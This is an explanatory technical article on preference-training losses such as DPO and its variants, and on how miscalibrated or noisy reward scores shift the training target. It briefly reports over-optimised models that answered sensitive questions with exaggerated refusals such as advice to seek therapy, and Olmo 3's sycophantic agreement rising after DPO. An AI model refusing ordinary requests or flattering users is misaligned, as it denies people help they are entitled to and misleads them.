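# Are preference losses with a reference model robust to noisy or miscalibrated reward scores?

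## How a reward score and a reference model set the training target

Preference training comes late in a language model's development, when the model already writes fluent text and follows instructions. Developers adjust it towards responses that people, or an automatic judge standing in for them, rate more highly. Most methods combine a reward score, a number for how good a response is, with a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. Training rewards high scores and penalises departures from the reference model. The score and the reference model together define a target probability distribution over possible responses, and the training loss moves the model towards it.

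Reward scores are estimates, usually from another neural network trained on a limited set of judgements. They can be on the wrong scale, vary at random from one scoring to the next, or consistently favour the wrong responses. How much harm these errors do depends on how the scores are used to set the training target.

### Scores from comparisons

In reinforcement learning terms, a language model is a policy. Lambert's online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (RLHF Book) defines a policy as a function from each state to a probability distribution over actions. In preference training, the state is the prompt x and the action is the whole response y, so π(y|x) is the probability that the model writes y in answer to x. The response normally receives a single score once it is complete.

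Nobody has a formula for the quality of a response, so developers collect comparisons instead. A rater sees two responses to the same prompt and picks one. The usual way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each response has a score r and that

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

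A score gap of 0 means an even split between raters, a gap of 1 means 73% prefer the first response, and a gap of 2 means 88%. The gap is the log-odds of the preference. Developers train a reward model to give the observed choices as high a probability as possible by minimising −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over all pairs, where y_w is the chosen response and y_l is the rejected one.

The model thus predicts some disagreement between raters, and less of it when one response is clearly better. Human comparisons in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) roughly fit this prediction. Raters compared summaries from different training methods and agreed with each other on 65% of pairs when the two methods were close in quality, and on 87% when one was plainly worse.

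In a Bradley-Terry model, predicted preferences depend only on the differences between reward scores. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change any predicted preference, which is why *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns against reading a single score as the probability that a response is correct.

### The objective and its solution

The penalty for leaving the reference model is a KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence:

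KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))],

where the average E runs over responses that π itself writes. It is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. The training objective is then to find the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The temperature β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from the reference model. A large β keeps the policy near the reference, and a small one lets it follow the scores further. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy among responses on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

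This problem has an exact solution. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, of the course that goes with the textbook, reaches it in a few steps. Divide the objective by β, flip its sign, and write r/β as log exp(r/β). Both terms now fit under one logarithm, and the task is to minimise

E[log( π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)) )].

This would be a KL divergence if the denominator were a probability distribution. It is not, because its values do not sum to 1 over all responses. Dividing them by their sum,

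Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β),

repairs that, and it changes the expression only by log Z(x), which does not depend on π. What remains is the KL divergence between π and

π∗(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

A KL divergence reaches zero only when its two distributions coincide, so π∗ is the optimum. This is the target distribution.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, the reference model writes A 80% of the time and B 20%, A scores 0 and B scores 2, and β = 1. The weight of A is 0.8 × e⁰ = 0.8, and the weight of B is 0.2 × e² ≈ 1.48. Their sum is Z ≈ 2.28, so the target gives B a probability of about 65%. Under Bradley-Terry, 88% of raters would prefer B, but the target still gives A a probability of about 35% because the reference model strongly favors A.

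*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) also interprets the formula as a Bayesian update, in which the reference model is the prior, the exponentiated score is the evidence, and the target is the posterior. Maximising the penalised reward is equivalent to minimising the divergence from that posterior. In this interpretation, an error in a score is an error in the evidence, and the exponential makes it multiplicative. If a response scores one point too high, its weight relative to the other responses is e^(1/β) times what it should be, or about 22,000 times at β = 0.1.

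### From the target to direct preference optimization

The formula for π∗ is hard to use because Z(x) sums over every response the model could produce. Z(x) can be estimated by sampling from the reference model and averaging exp(r/β), but rare responses with very high scores dominate that average. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) calculated in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* that with normally distributed scores and β = 0.1, a usable estimate would take about 10^40 samples.

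Rafailov and colleagues avoided the sum by running the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the score gives

r(x, y) = β log(π∗(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The first term on the right is the implicit reward, the reward that a policy expresses through its departure from the reference. The second is the same for every response to the prompt, so it drops out when one subtracts the score of one response from that of another:

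r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = β log(π∗(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x)) − β log(π∗(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)).

In the two-response case, the implicit reward of B is log(0.65/0.20) ≈ 1.18 and that of A is log(0.35/0.80) ≈ −0.82. Neither equals the response's original score, but they differ by 2, just as the original scores do.

Bradley-Terry needs nothing except this difference. Putting the implicit rewards into it in place of the scores, with the policy in training in place of π∗, yields the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO):

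−log σ( β log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)) ).

A developer can minimise this loss on a file of labelled pairs, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training. Each update raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. A weight between 0 and 1 scales the update. It is near 1 when the policy's implicit reward ranks the rejected response higher, and near 0 when it ranks the chosen response higher by a wide margin.

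DPO still has a reward model, but the policy itself fills that role. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, this implicit reward can represent any set of Bradley-Terry preferences, so DPO loses no generality by skipping a separate reward model. It has the same optimum as the two-stage method if the raters' preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and there are enough preference pairs. The loss constrains only the difference between the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses, so, as Lambert points out, training can reduce the loss while the chosen response becomes less probable, as long as the rejected one's probability falls faster.

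### Three ways for scores to enter

In the classical pipeline, the reward score enters the training objective as a number. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) describes the learned reward there as a surrogate for an unknown human reward, and any discrepancy between the two affects the policy at its full numerical size. Some losses in the DPO family also use scores as numbers. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies one that trains the policy to match the gap in implicit reward to a constant η times the gap between the reward model's scores.

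Other setups use the scores only to make labels. Sun and colleagues sampled several responses to each of 120,000 prompts, scored them with a large reward model, and kept the top response as "chosen" and a random other one as "rejected". When DPO trains on such pairs, it uses the order of the two scores but not the size of the gap, so a near-tie and a large difference produce the same label. The original DPO paper also turned scores into labels in one of its three tasks, where a sentiment classifier ranked continuations of film reviews. Matrenok and colleagues found that 8-billion-parameter models trained on labels were more biased towards long answers than models trained on the scores themselves.

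When humans label the pairs, no reward score is involved, although the labels can still be wrong. According to the RLHF Book, getting the most out of human data costs hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, and as of 2026 no open model had been released with fully open human preference data. Pairs can also be labeled without humans or scores. About half of the preference pairs for Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, were labeled by a rule of thumb that prefers a large model's response to a small model's.

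The leading post-training recipes no longer use DPO. In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers* (2026), Timbers dates the change to the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and says that developers now bring preferences into the reinforcement-learning stage, for instance through a reward model. Some smaller and open models are still trained with DPO, including those that *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) and *Limite 1B* (2026) describe.

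### Kinds of error

Let r∗(x, y) be a calibrated score, meaning that the difference between two responses' scores equals the log-odds that people prefer the first to the second. We judge a reward model's errors against r∗. A reward model can depart from r∗ in several ways, and real reward models combine them.

| Kind of error | Score in place of r∗ | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Per-prompt offset | r∗ + b(x) | Every answer to one question scores 5 points too high. |
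| Wrong global scale | a · r∗ | All scores, on all prompts, are three times too large. |
| Scale that varies by prompt | a(x) · r∗ | Gaps are three times too large on mathematics and correct on poetry. |
| Order-preserving distortion | f(r∗), with f increasing | Scores of 1, 2 and 9 become 1, 2 and 3. |
| Fresh noise | r∗ + ε, new at each scoring | A judge gives the same essay 6 today and 8 tomorrow. |
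| Fixed error | r∗ + e(x, y), the same each time | One particular faulty proof always scores 2 points too high. |
| Systematic bias | r∗ + an error that follows some feature | Each extra paragraph adds half a point, whatever it contains. |

Adding the same offset to every score for a prompt doesn't change the target. Rafailov and colleagues proved that two reward functions that differ only by a function of the prompt imply the same preferences and the same optimal policy. In the example with A and B, adding 5 to both scores multiplies both weights and Z by e⁵, so the probabilities don't change. Errors of scale do change the target, because multiplying the scores by a factor greater than 1 has the same effect as lowering β.

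Matrenok and colleagues deliberately apply an order-preserving distortion. They replace each score with the share of the reference model's responses that score no higher. This makes Z(x) computable but discards the original gaps between scores.

Scoring a response ten times and averaging the scores reduces fresh noise, but not a fixed error that the reward model repeats on every pass. Systematic bias is fixed error that follows a pattern, so it does not cancel across responses either, and a policy can learn the pattern. Rafailov and colleagues found an example when they used GPT-4 as a judge. With a simple prompt, GPT-4 favored longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, and it gave DPO a 47% win rate against the main rival method, compared with 58% from human raters. A prompt that also asked for concision raised GPT-4's figure to 54%.

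A bias can also be impossible to see in any single label. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 sycophantically agreed with users at successive stages of its training. The rate more than doubled after DPO. It was lower when DPO used only the pairs labelled by a GPT judge than when it used only the pairs from the model-size rule.

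### Right order and right gaps

Reward-model leaderboards usually report accuracy, the share of pairs in which the better response gets the higher score. Calibration concerns the size of the gap between the two scores, and a reward model can have either without the other.

A reward model that multiplies every calibrated gap by five still orders every pair correctly, but it is overconfident. Where 73% of people prefer the first response, the calibrated gap is 1. The model gives a gap of 5, which Bradley-Terry converts to 99.3%. A reward model can also be calibrated but inaccurate. If it always puts a gap of 0.4 between two responses and scores the better one higher in six pairs out of ten, its confidence of 60% matches how often it is right, but it still orders four pairs in ten incorrectly.

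The second reward model is calibrated only on average. If each gap equalled the log-odds for its own pair, the order would also be correct. The target distribution depends on this stricter property because each gap enters the exponential separately. Researchers usually measure average calibration with the expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the difference between each group's confidence and its share of correct predictions.

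On the benchmark RewardBench, *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports that a baseline model had 70% accuracy and a 27% calibration error, while the best of its own reward models had 91% accuracy and a 5% calibration error. Both measures improved together, but multiplying all the scores by a constant would have changed the calibration error and not the accuracy. *WildReward* (2026) reports a calibration error below 3% after fitting two constants on half of the data. Its accuracy also rose with the score gap, reaching 87% on the half of the pairs with the widest gaps. The gaps therefore carried information about confidence, but a low calibration error after such a fit is weak evidence about whether the raw scores were on the right scale.

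A further limit of these tests is that they check confidence against correctness, while a calibrated gap has to match how people would split between two acceptable answers. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026), for instance, examines Bradley-Terry reward models on RewardBench 2, where each prompt has four responses and the benchmark marks one as correct.

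## How reward scale and temperature change the target

The effect of scale is easiest to see by comparing two responses to the same prompt. Z(x) cancels in the ratio of their target probabilities:

π∗(y₁|x) / π∗(y₂|x) = [π_ref(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)] × exp( (r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)) / β ).

The target odds between two responses equal the reference model's odds multiplied by a factor that depends only on the score gap divided by β. The odds for all pairs determine the whole target distribution.

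### Shifting and stretching the scores

A per-prompt offset cancels in the score gap, so it leaves the target unchanged. Multiplying every score by c changes gap/β to c × gap/β, which equals gap/(β/c), so it has the same effect as dividing β by c. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that two reward models can therefore agree on the ranking of every pair of responses and still produce different policies.

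Multiplying the scores and β by the same positive number leaves the target unchanged, as *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) notes. A value of β therefore means little without knowing the scale of the scores it divides. For example, scores from 0 to 100 with β = 10 give the same target as those scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1 with β = 0.1.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The reference model generates them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their calibrated scores are 1, 2 and 3, and β = 1. The weights are 0.5e ≈ 1.36, 0.3e² ≈ 2.22 and 0.2e³ ≈ 4.02. Dividing each by their sum, about 7.59, gives target probabilities of 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. The table shows how the target changes when a reward model gives the same scores on a different scale. Its last column is the training objective under the original scores, which is their mean minus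 the KL divergence.

| Scores multiplied by | Target probabilities | Mean original score | KL from reference | Original objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (reference model) | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 1.70 | 0 | 1.70 |
| ½ | 0.33, 0.32, 0.35 | 2.03 | 0.08 | 1.94 |
| 1 | 0.18, 0.29, 0.53 | 2.35 | 0.32 | 2.03 |
| 2 | 0.04, 0.16, 0.80 | 2.76 | 0.92 | 1.85 |
| 4 | 0.00, 0.03, 0.97 | 2.97 | 1.47 | 1.50 |

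Halving the scores leaves the three responses almost equally likely, while doubling them gives the best one a probability of 80%. At four times the right scale, the mean score is nearly as high as it can be, but the model has moved so far from the reference that the original objective is lower than it would have been with no training.

As the effective temperature rises without limit, the target approaches the reference model, and as the temperature falls to zero, the target keeps only the highest-scoring responses that the reference model can produce (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026, *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*). *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (2026) proves that, for every target in between, no other distribution reaches the same mean score with a smaller KL divergence from the reference model. A global scale error therefore keeps the target on the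 best available trade-off between score and divergence, but moves it to a point that the developer did not choose. A developer who knows the scale factor c can undo the error by multiplying β by c.

Flattening the trained model's distribution is not a substitute for that correction, because it changes the exponents on both the reference model and the reward, which Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino treat as separate settings. For example, raising each probability in the target for doubled scores to the power ½ and renormalising returns the score gaps to their proper size, but it also replaces the reference probabilities with their square roots. The result is 0.13, 0.27 and 0.60 instead of the intended 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53.

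### How far a given scale moves the model

The distance between the target and the reference model depends on how much the scores vary among the reference model's own responses to a prompt. Suppose they follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. The density of a score r under the target is proportional to its density under the reference model times exp(r/β):

exp( −(r − m)² / (2s²) ) × exp(r/β).

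Completing the square turns the exponent into −(r − m − s²/β)² / (2s²) plus a constant. The distribution is therefore still normal, with standard deviation s and mean m + s²/β. Training to the optimum would raise the mean score by s²/β.

The KL cost takes one more step. The log-ratio between target and reference is r/β − log Z. For a normal variable Y, the average of exp(Y) is exp(mean + variance/2), the identity that *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* (2026) also uses, so log Z = m/β + s²/(2β²). Averaging the log-ratio over the target gives

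(m + s²/β)/β − m/β − s²/(2β²) = s²/(2β²).

Only the ratio s/β matters here. The mean score rises by s/β standard deviations, and the KL divergence is (s/β)²/2 nats. Doubling the scores doubles the rise in standard deviations and quadruples the KL divergence.

Real scores are not exactly normal, but these formulas follow from a more general rule. As 1/β increases, the mean score rises at a rate equal to the variance of the scores under the current target. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) proves that, for bounded scores, the KL divergence rises at that variance times 1/β. With normal scores the variance stays at s², and integrating the two rates gives the formulas. With bounded scores the variance eventually shrinks, because the target concentrates on the highest-scoring responses. In the three-response example s² = 0.61, so at the original scale the formulas predict a rise of 0.61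 in the mean score and a KL divergence of 0.31, close to the true 0.65 and 0.32. For doubled scores they predict 1.22 for both, but the true rise is 1.06 and the true KL divergence is 0.92. At four times the scale they predict a rise of 2.44, although the best response is only 1.3 points above the reference mean.

The formulas also imply that the gain in score equals s√(2·KL). *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) proves that no policy can exceed this gain when the scores have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. In Anthropic's experiments in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training. That agreement doesn't show that the models reached their targets. The runs used a KL coefficient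 β of 0.001, and with s = 1 the formulas would put the target 1,000 points above the reference model, at a KL divergence of 500,000 nats. The divergence typically stayed below 100 nats, and the researchers thought the penalty might have been unnecessary. In such a run, how far the model moves depends on the length of training and hardly at all on β.

### When the scale differs between prompts

A scale factor in the reward scores is easy to correct if it is the same for all prompts, but harder if it varies by prompt. For example, the scores might have a standard deviation of 0.5 on one prompt and 5 on another, with β = 1 for both.

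| Standard deviation of scores | Rise in mean score | Rise in standard deviations | KL cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 nats |
| 5 | 25 | 5 | 12.5 nats |

On the first prompt, about 31% of the reference model's responses score higher than the target's average. On the second, only about one in 3.5 million does. Training therefore barely changes the model on the first prompt, but on the second the model has to produce text that the reference model would almost never write.

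No single β fixes this, because the loss depends on s/β and changing β divides both values of s by the same number. With β = 10, the second prompt's loss is 0.125 nats, but the first's falls to 0.00125 and its scores have almost no effect. With β = 0.1, the first prompt's loss is 12.5 nats and the second's is 1,250. The second loss stays 100 times the first unless each prompt has its own β or its scores are rescaled separately.

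Whether the target should shift more on prompts with a wider spread of scores depends on why the spreads differ. On a hard mathematics problem, some answers are right and others useless, so calibrated scores will be far apart. Ten polite replies to a greeting may be almost equally good. In that case, the objective correctly produces a larger shift on the mathematics problem, and forcing both prompts to the same spread would discard real information. But a wide spread is an error if it comes from how the reward model tends to score one kind of prompt. The scores alone are not enough to tell which case applies.

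The spread of reward scores also depends on the model that writes the responses. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the same reward model can give widely spread scores to one language model's likely responses and nearly equal scores to another's. A β that worked with one reference model can therefore be far too weak or too strong with the next, even if the reward model stays the same.

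The Anthropic experiment shows how unevenly one coefficient can act. Earlier in the project, many policies answered any remotely sensitive question with the same exaggerated response, such as advice to seek therapy. The researchers concluded that they had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness. Scores on harmlessness prompts had reached the upper tail of the reward model's data, while scores on helpfulness prompts remained in its ordinary range. The researchers attributed this to refusal being easy to learn, not to a difference in scale, so the result parallels the calculation above but does not test it.

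Some methods vary β within the training set. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that a single β may be suboptimal, and adjusts β for each preference pair according to how the model's preference between the two responses changes when β changes slightly. Because this adjustment relies on the policy's own probabilities, it can reflect how confidently the policy separates a pair, but not the size of a reward model's error.

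### What calibration adds

With calibrated scores and β = 1, the target multiplies the reference model's odds between two responses by the odds that people prefer the first to the second. At a smaller β, it first raises those human odds to the power 1/β. If raters split 60 to 40, the human odds are 1.5, so at β = 0.1 the target multiplies the reference odds by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. If the reward model's score gaps are three times too large, that factor becomes 1.5³⁰, or about 190,000.

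Here, overconfidence lowers the effective temperature, so the target is the one a calibrated reward model would produce at β/3. Underconfidence has the opposite effect and leaves the model closer to the reference than intended. In the Anthropic experiment, reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons were very well calibrated, while those trained on helpfulness and harmlessness together were slightly underconfident. Calibration worsened at higher scores, and training moves the policy toward those scores. The average calibration error that papers usually report is unsigned, so a developer can't tell from it whether to raise or lower β.

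Setting the effective temperature too low can make a model's text worse. *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning* (2025) varied the temperature of its own loss and found that a setting of 0.1 produced less diverse and more toxic text, which two AI judges rated lower. Moderately higher temperatures did little harm. This ablation covered only one method, and training instability may explain part of the result.

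A developer who tries several values of β and keeps the best has already compensated for any global scale error. Calibration then matters mainly when a new reward model replaces the old one, two reward models are added together, or the error differs between prompts. Lamparth and colleagues note that subtracting a feature such as length from the reward also changes the scale of the scores, which interacts with the KL penalty. If length accounts for 36% of the variance of normally distributed scores, and the correction removes exactly that part, the policy's KL divergence from the reference model at the same β also falls by 36%. Someone comparing the new policy with the old one could mistake this drop for an effect of removing the length bias.

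Errors that preserve the order of responses but not the proportions between gaps are harder to fix. In the three-response example, suppose the reward model gives scores of 1, 2.9 and 3 instead of 1, 2 and 3. Every pair is still in the right order, so accuracy remains 100%. But the target becomes 0.13, 0.50 and 0.37, which makes the second-best response the most likely. No choice of β restores the original target, because one gap has nearly doubled while the other has shrunk to a tenth of its size.

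Some objectives distort the scores in this way by design. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) proves that training for the best of k responses, instead of the average response, has the same optimum as ordinary training on transformed scores. The transformation multiplies a small gap at reward u by k·F(u)^(k−1), where F(u) is the share of the optimal policy's responses that score no higher than u. It preserves the ranking among responses the policy actually produces. With k = 4, gaps near the median shrink by half and gaps near the top grow fourfold, so the best responses are in effect trained at a quarter of the nominal temperature.

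*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves that if a reward ranks all responses correctly, its optimal policy has a higher mean true reward than the reference model, provided that the reference gives every response some probability and the true rewards are not all equal. This holds because the exponential weights rise with the true reward, so reweighting always moves probability towards better responses on balance. In the distorted example, the mean true score is 2.25, above the reference model's 1.70 but below the correct target's 2.35. The guarantee does not account for the KL penalty. The policy trained on fourfold scores in the first table also has a higher mean true reward than the reference, but it is worse than the reference by the full objective.

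Scale also affects training speed. Razin and colleagues prove that policy-gradient training is slow when the scores of likely responses vary little, however accurate the reward model is. As the variance shrinks, the time needed to reach a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. Multiplying all scores by c multiplies the variance by c². In their experiments, which first put the reward models on a common scale, training with a higher-variance reward model sometimes produced a better policy than training with the true reward. If a reward model is calibrated but its scores are nearly flat, it may define the right target, but training may move the policy only part of the way there in the time available.

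One objection to treating calibration as the ideal is that a calibrated gap measures how consistently people prefer one response, not how much better it is. If nearly everyone prefers the version of an answer without a spelling mistake, and just as many prefer the version without a dangerous instruction, the two gaps would be equal. The Anthropic researchers used the raw preference score as the reward but wrote that they had no good reason to do so beyond simplicity and earlier practice. They expected that penalising bad behaviour more strongly might work better. Such a penalty would deliberately depart from calibration, and a developer would then have to judge whether the departure is the intended one.

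### Losses with two temperatures

Some losses scale the scores and the policy's log-ratios separately. Sun and colleagues examined one that matches implicit reward gaps to η times the score gaps. An exact match makes the policy proportional to π_ref exp(ηr/β), so the effective temperature is β/η, and doubling both η and β leaves the optimum unchanged.

Anchored DPO (ADPO), which Wang (2025) introduced in *ADPO* for noisy preference data, has a similar pair. For each prompt it takes a set of candidate responses and turns their scores into a probability distribution q, for example with q proportional to exp(r/β_r). It then divides the policy's log-ratios log(π/π_ref) by a second temperature τ, converts them into probabilities p̃ with a softmax (exponentiate and normalise), and minimises the KL divergence from q to p̃. If the policy can match q exactly, then

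(π/π_ref)^(1/τ) ∝ q, and so π ∝ π_ref · q^τ.

Substituting the formula for q gives π ∝ π_ref exp(τr/β_r). Only the ratio τ/β_r matters at the optimum, and the effective temperature is β_r/τ. Raising β_r keeps the policy closer to the reference model, while raising τ lets it move further away. When training generates new responses, Wang's algorithm also standardises each candidate set's scores before dividing by β_r, so the ratio then multiplies scores measured in units of that set's spread.

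Away from the optimum the two temperatures do different things. The gradient of the loss with respect to a response's log-probability is (p̃ − q)/τ. At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so p̃ is uniform over the candidates. For three candidates with scores 1, 2 and 3, the following settings all have the same optimum:

| β_r and τ | Distribution q | Size of first gradient on the best response |
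|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.00000, 0.00005, 0.99995 | 6.7 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.09, 0.24, 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 10 and 10 | 0.30, 0.33, 0.37 | 0.0034 |

The first gradient is about 2,000 times larger in the top row than in the bottom row. In the top row it also pushes the middle and worst responses down almost equally hard, although their log-ratios differ at the optimum. Wang shows that, for a given q, the curvature of the loss around its minimum scales with 1/τ². Here q also becomes more extreme, which outweighs that factor for the middle response. The curvature along its log-ratio is about 0.19 with both temperatures at 1, and 0.005 with both at 0.1. Training with small temperatures would start fast but then be slow to separate the middle response from the worst. An optimiser that rescales its steps can offset some of this, but two runs with the same optimum can still stop in different places.

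A developer also needs to know whether q already contains the reference model. If q is proportional to π_ref exp(r/β_r), the full target from the earlier sections, the optimum becomes π_ref^(1+τ) exp(τr/β_r), which counts the reference twice. With both temperatures at 1, the probabilities in the three-response example become 0.32, 0.31 and 0.37 instead of 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. Wang warns of a related case in which a teacher model serves as both the reference and q, making the optimum a sharpened copy of the teacher.

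Updating the reference model lowers the effective temperature even when β stays the same. After one round of training to the optimum, the policy is proportional to π_ref exp(r/β). If that policy becomes the new reference, a second round multiplies it by exp(r/β) again, so after k rounds the policy is proportional to π_ref exp(kr/β), where π_ref is the original reference. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) derives this equivalence between k rounds and a temperature of β/k, and tests it. The reward model's scores behaved as the formula predicts, but the true reward was significantly higher with reference resets than with a lower β. The formula cannot explain this difference, which shows that the path to the target also affected the result.

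### Amplifying the reward but not the penalty

For any policy, the objective falls short of its maximum by β times the KL divergence from that policy to the target. If scores are normally distributed and the reward model multiplies calibrated scores by a factor c, this shortfall is (c − 1)² times the gain over the reference that correct training would have brought. Halving the scores loses a quarter of that gain, doubling them loses all of it, and tripling them leaves the model worse than the reference by three times the gain. Overstating the scale is therefore more harmful than understating it by the same factor, at least if β correctly weights divergence against reward.

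*Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Barke, 2026) uses a simulation to show this effect during training. The paper studies methods that give a model hints so that it finds more successful answers. If hinted sampling produces every successful answer α times as often, and the update does not correct for this, the reward gradient grows by a factor of α while the gradient of the KL penalty does not. After rescaling the step size, the penalty has 1/α of its intended strength.

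Kim and Barke used a lookup table as the policy, which generated one of 81 possible four-token sequences from a three-token vocabulary. Three sequences had a reward of 1, nine had a reward of ½, and the rest had a reward of 0. The KL coefficient was 0.4, and the policy started uniform. They ran 400 updates for each of six values of α from 1/16 to 64. They computed the gradients exactly so that sampling noise could not explain the differences between runs, and divided the learning rate by α so that larger steps could not explain them either.

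In every run, the objective with the altered penalty rose as training proceeded. The original objective did so only at first when α was above 1: it peaked near step 70 and then fell. When α was below 1 it did not fall, but levelled off at a much lower reward. The formula for the target explains the pattern. At the starting point the KL penalty has no gradient, so all the runs begin in the same direction, and those with a weakened penalty pass the region where the original objective is highest and keep going. Because the task is so small, one can calculate where each run would end if it reached its optimum, using an effective temperature of 0.4/α:

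| Amplification α | Mean reward at the optimum | KL from start | Original objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 1/4 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 3.17 | −0.28 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 3.30 | −0.32 |

Fourfold amplification lowers the original objective well below its starting value, and further amplification lowers it only slightly more because the policy has almost no reward left to gain. Kim and Barke point out that someone monitoring only the altered objective would see steady progress throughout. They also note that the amplified runs earned more raw reward, which may be worth the extra divergence. The reward in this simulation was exact, so the only harm from optimizing it too strongly was that the policy moved further from the reference model.

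## How an error in a score passes through each loss

Real reward models also make errors in individual scores, and the same error can change the trained model a lot under one loss and not at all under another. For two responses y₁ and y₂ to the same prompt, let g be the reward model's score for y₁ minus its score for y₂, and let Δ be the same difference in the policy's implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref). Training changes Δ, and a loss's target margin is the value of Δ at which that loss is smallest.

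### The target margin of each loss

Sun and colleagues showed that many preference losses train the policy to bring Δ close to a target margin, and differ in the target they choose and how they measure distance from it. The table below adapts their table and adds the derivative of each loss with respect to Δ. Where a loss needs a label, y₁ is the chosen response. Gradient descent raises Δ when the derivative is negative and lowers it when the derivative is positive, so training settles where the derivative is zero.

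| Loss | Formula for one pair | Derivative with respect to Δ | Target margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(Δ) | σ(Δ) − 1 | Infinite |
| cDPO | −c log σ(Δ) − (1 − c) log σ(−Δ) | σ(Δ) − c | log(c/(1 − c)) |
| IPO | (Δ − ½)² | 2(Δ − ½) | ½ |
| Reward distillation, REBEL | (Δ − g)² | 2(Δ − g) | g |
| RPO with backward KL | KL divergence from a coin with bias σ(g) to one with bias σ(Δ) | σ(Δ) − σ(g) | g |

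Conservative DPO (cDPO) smooths the labels. It treats each label as correct with probability c instead of with certainty, so at c = 0.9 the target margin is log 9 ≈ 2.2 for every pair.

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) introduced identity preference optimization (IPO), with a margin of 1/(2β) in units of log-probability. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) multiplies through by β, which makes the margin a constant ½.

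Reward distillation uses the score gap as its regression target. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) proved in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* that if the training pairs cover every possible response, the policy that minimises this loss also maximises the KL-penalised reward. *REBEL* (Gao, Chang and colleagues, 2024) repeats this kind of regression, using the policy from each round as the reference model for the next. In each round, an exact fit multiplies the reference model's probabilities by the exponential of the scores.

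The last row is the backward-KL form of Reward-aware Preference Optimization (RPO), which converts the score gap g into a probability σ(g), called a soft label. The loss is −σ(g) log σ(Δ) − (1 − σ(g)) log σ(−Δ), plus a term that does not depend on the policy. Its derivative with respect to Δ is −σ(g)(1 − σ(Δ)) + (1 − σ(g))σ(Δ), which simplifies to σ(Δ) − σ(g). Sun and colleagues prove that as g grows without limit, the soft label approaches 1 and the loss becomes the DPO loss.

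If a scale error triples the scores, the target margin triples in the last two rows of the table and stays the same in the first three.

### More than two responses

The soft-label loss extends to K responses in the same way as ADPO. The loss is −Σ q_k log p_k, where q₁, …, q_K are the softmax of the scores and p₁, …, p_K are the softmax of the implicit rewards. Its derivative with respect to the k-th implicit reward is p_k − q_k.

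RPO with backward KL and InfoNCA share this form with ADPO but put the temperatures in different places. *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) derives InfoNCA from the problem of guessing which of K shuffled responses came from the target distribution, when the other K − 1 came from the reference model. The probability that it was response k is proportional to its target probability divided by its reference probability, and therefore to exp(r_k/α), where α is the temperature on the scores. In the practical version of the loss, a second temperature β multiplies the policy's log-ratios, so the effective temperature is αβ. With two responses, as α approaches zero, q puts all its weight on the higher-scored response and InfoNCA becomes DPO.

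DPO is a special case of ADPO with two responses, hard labels, the usual reference model and τ = 1/β. Wang presents it as the case with a uniform reference model, but DPO's loss includes the reference model's log-probabilities.

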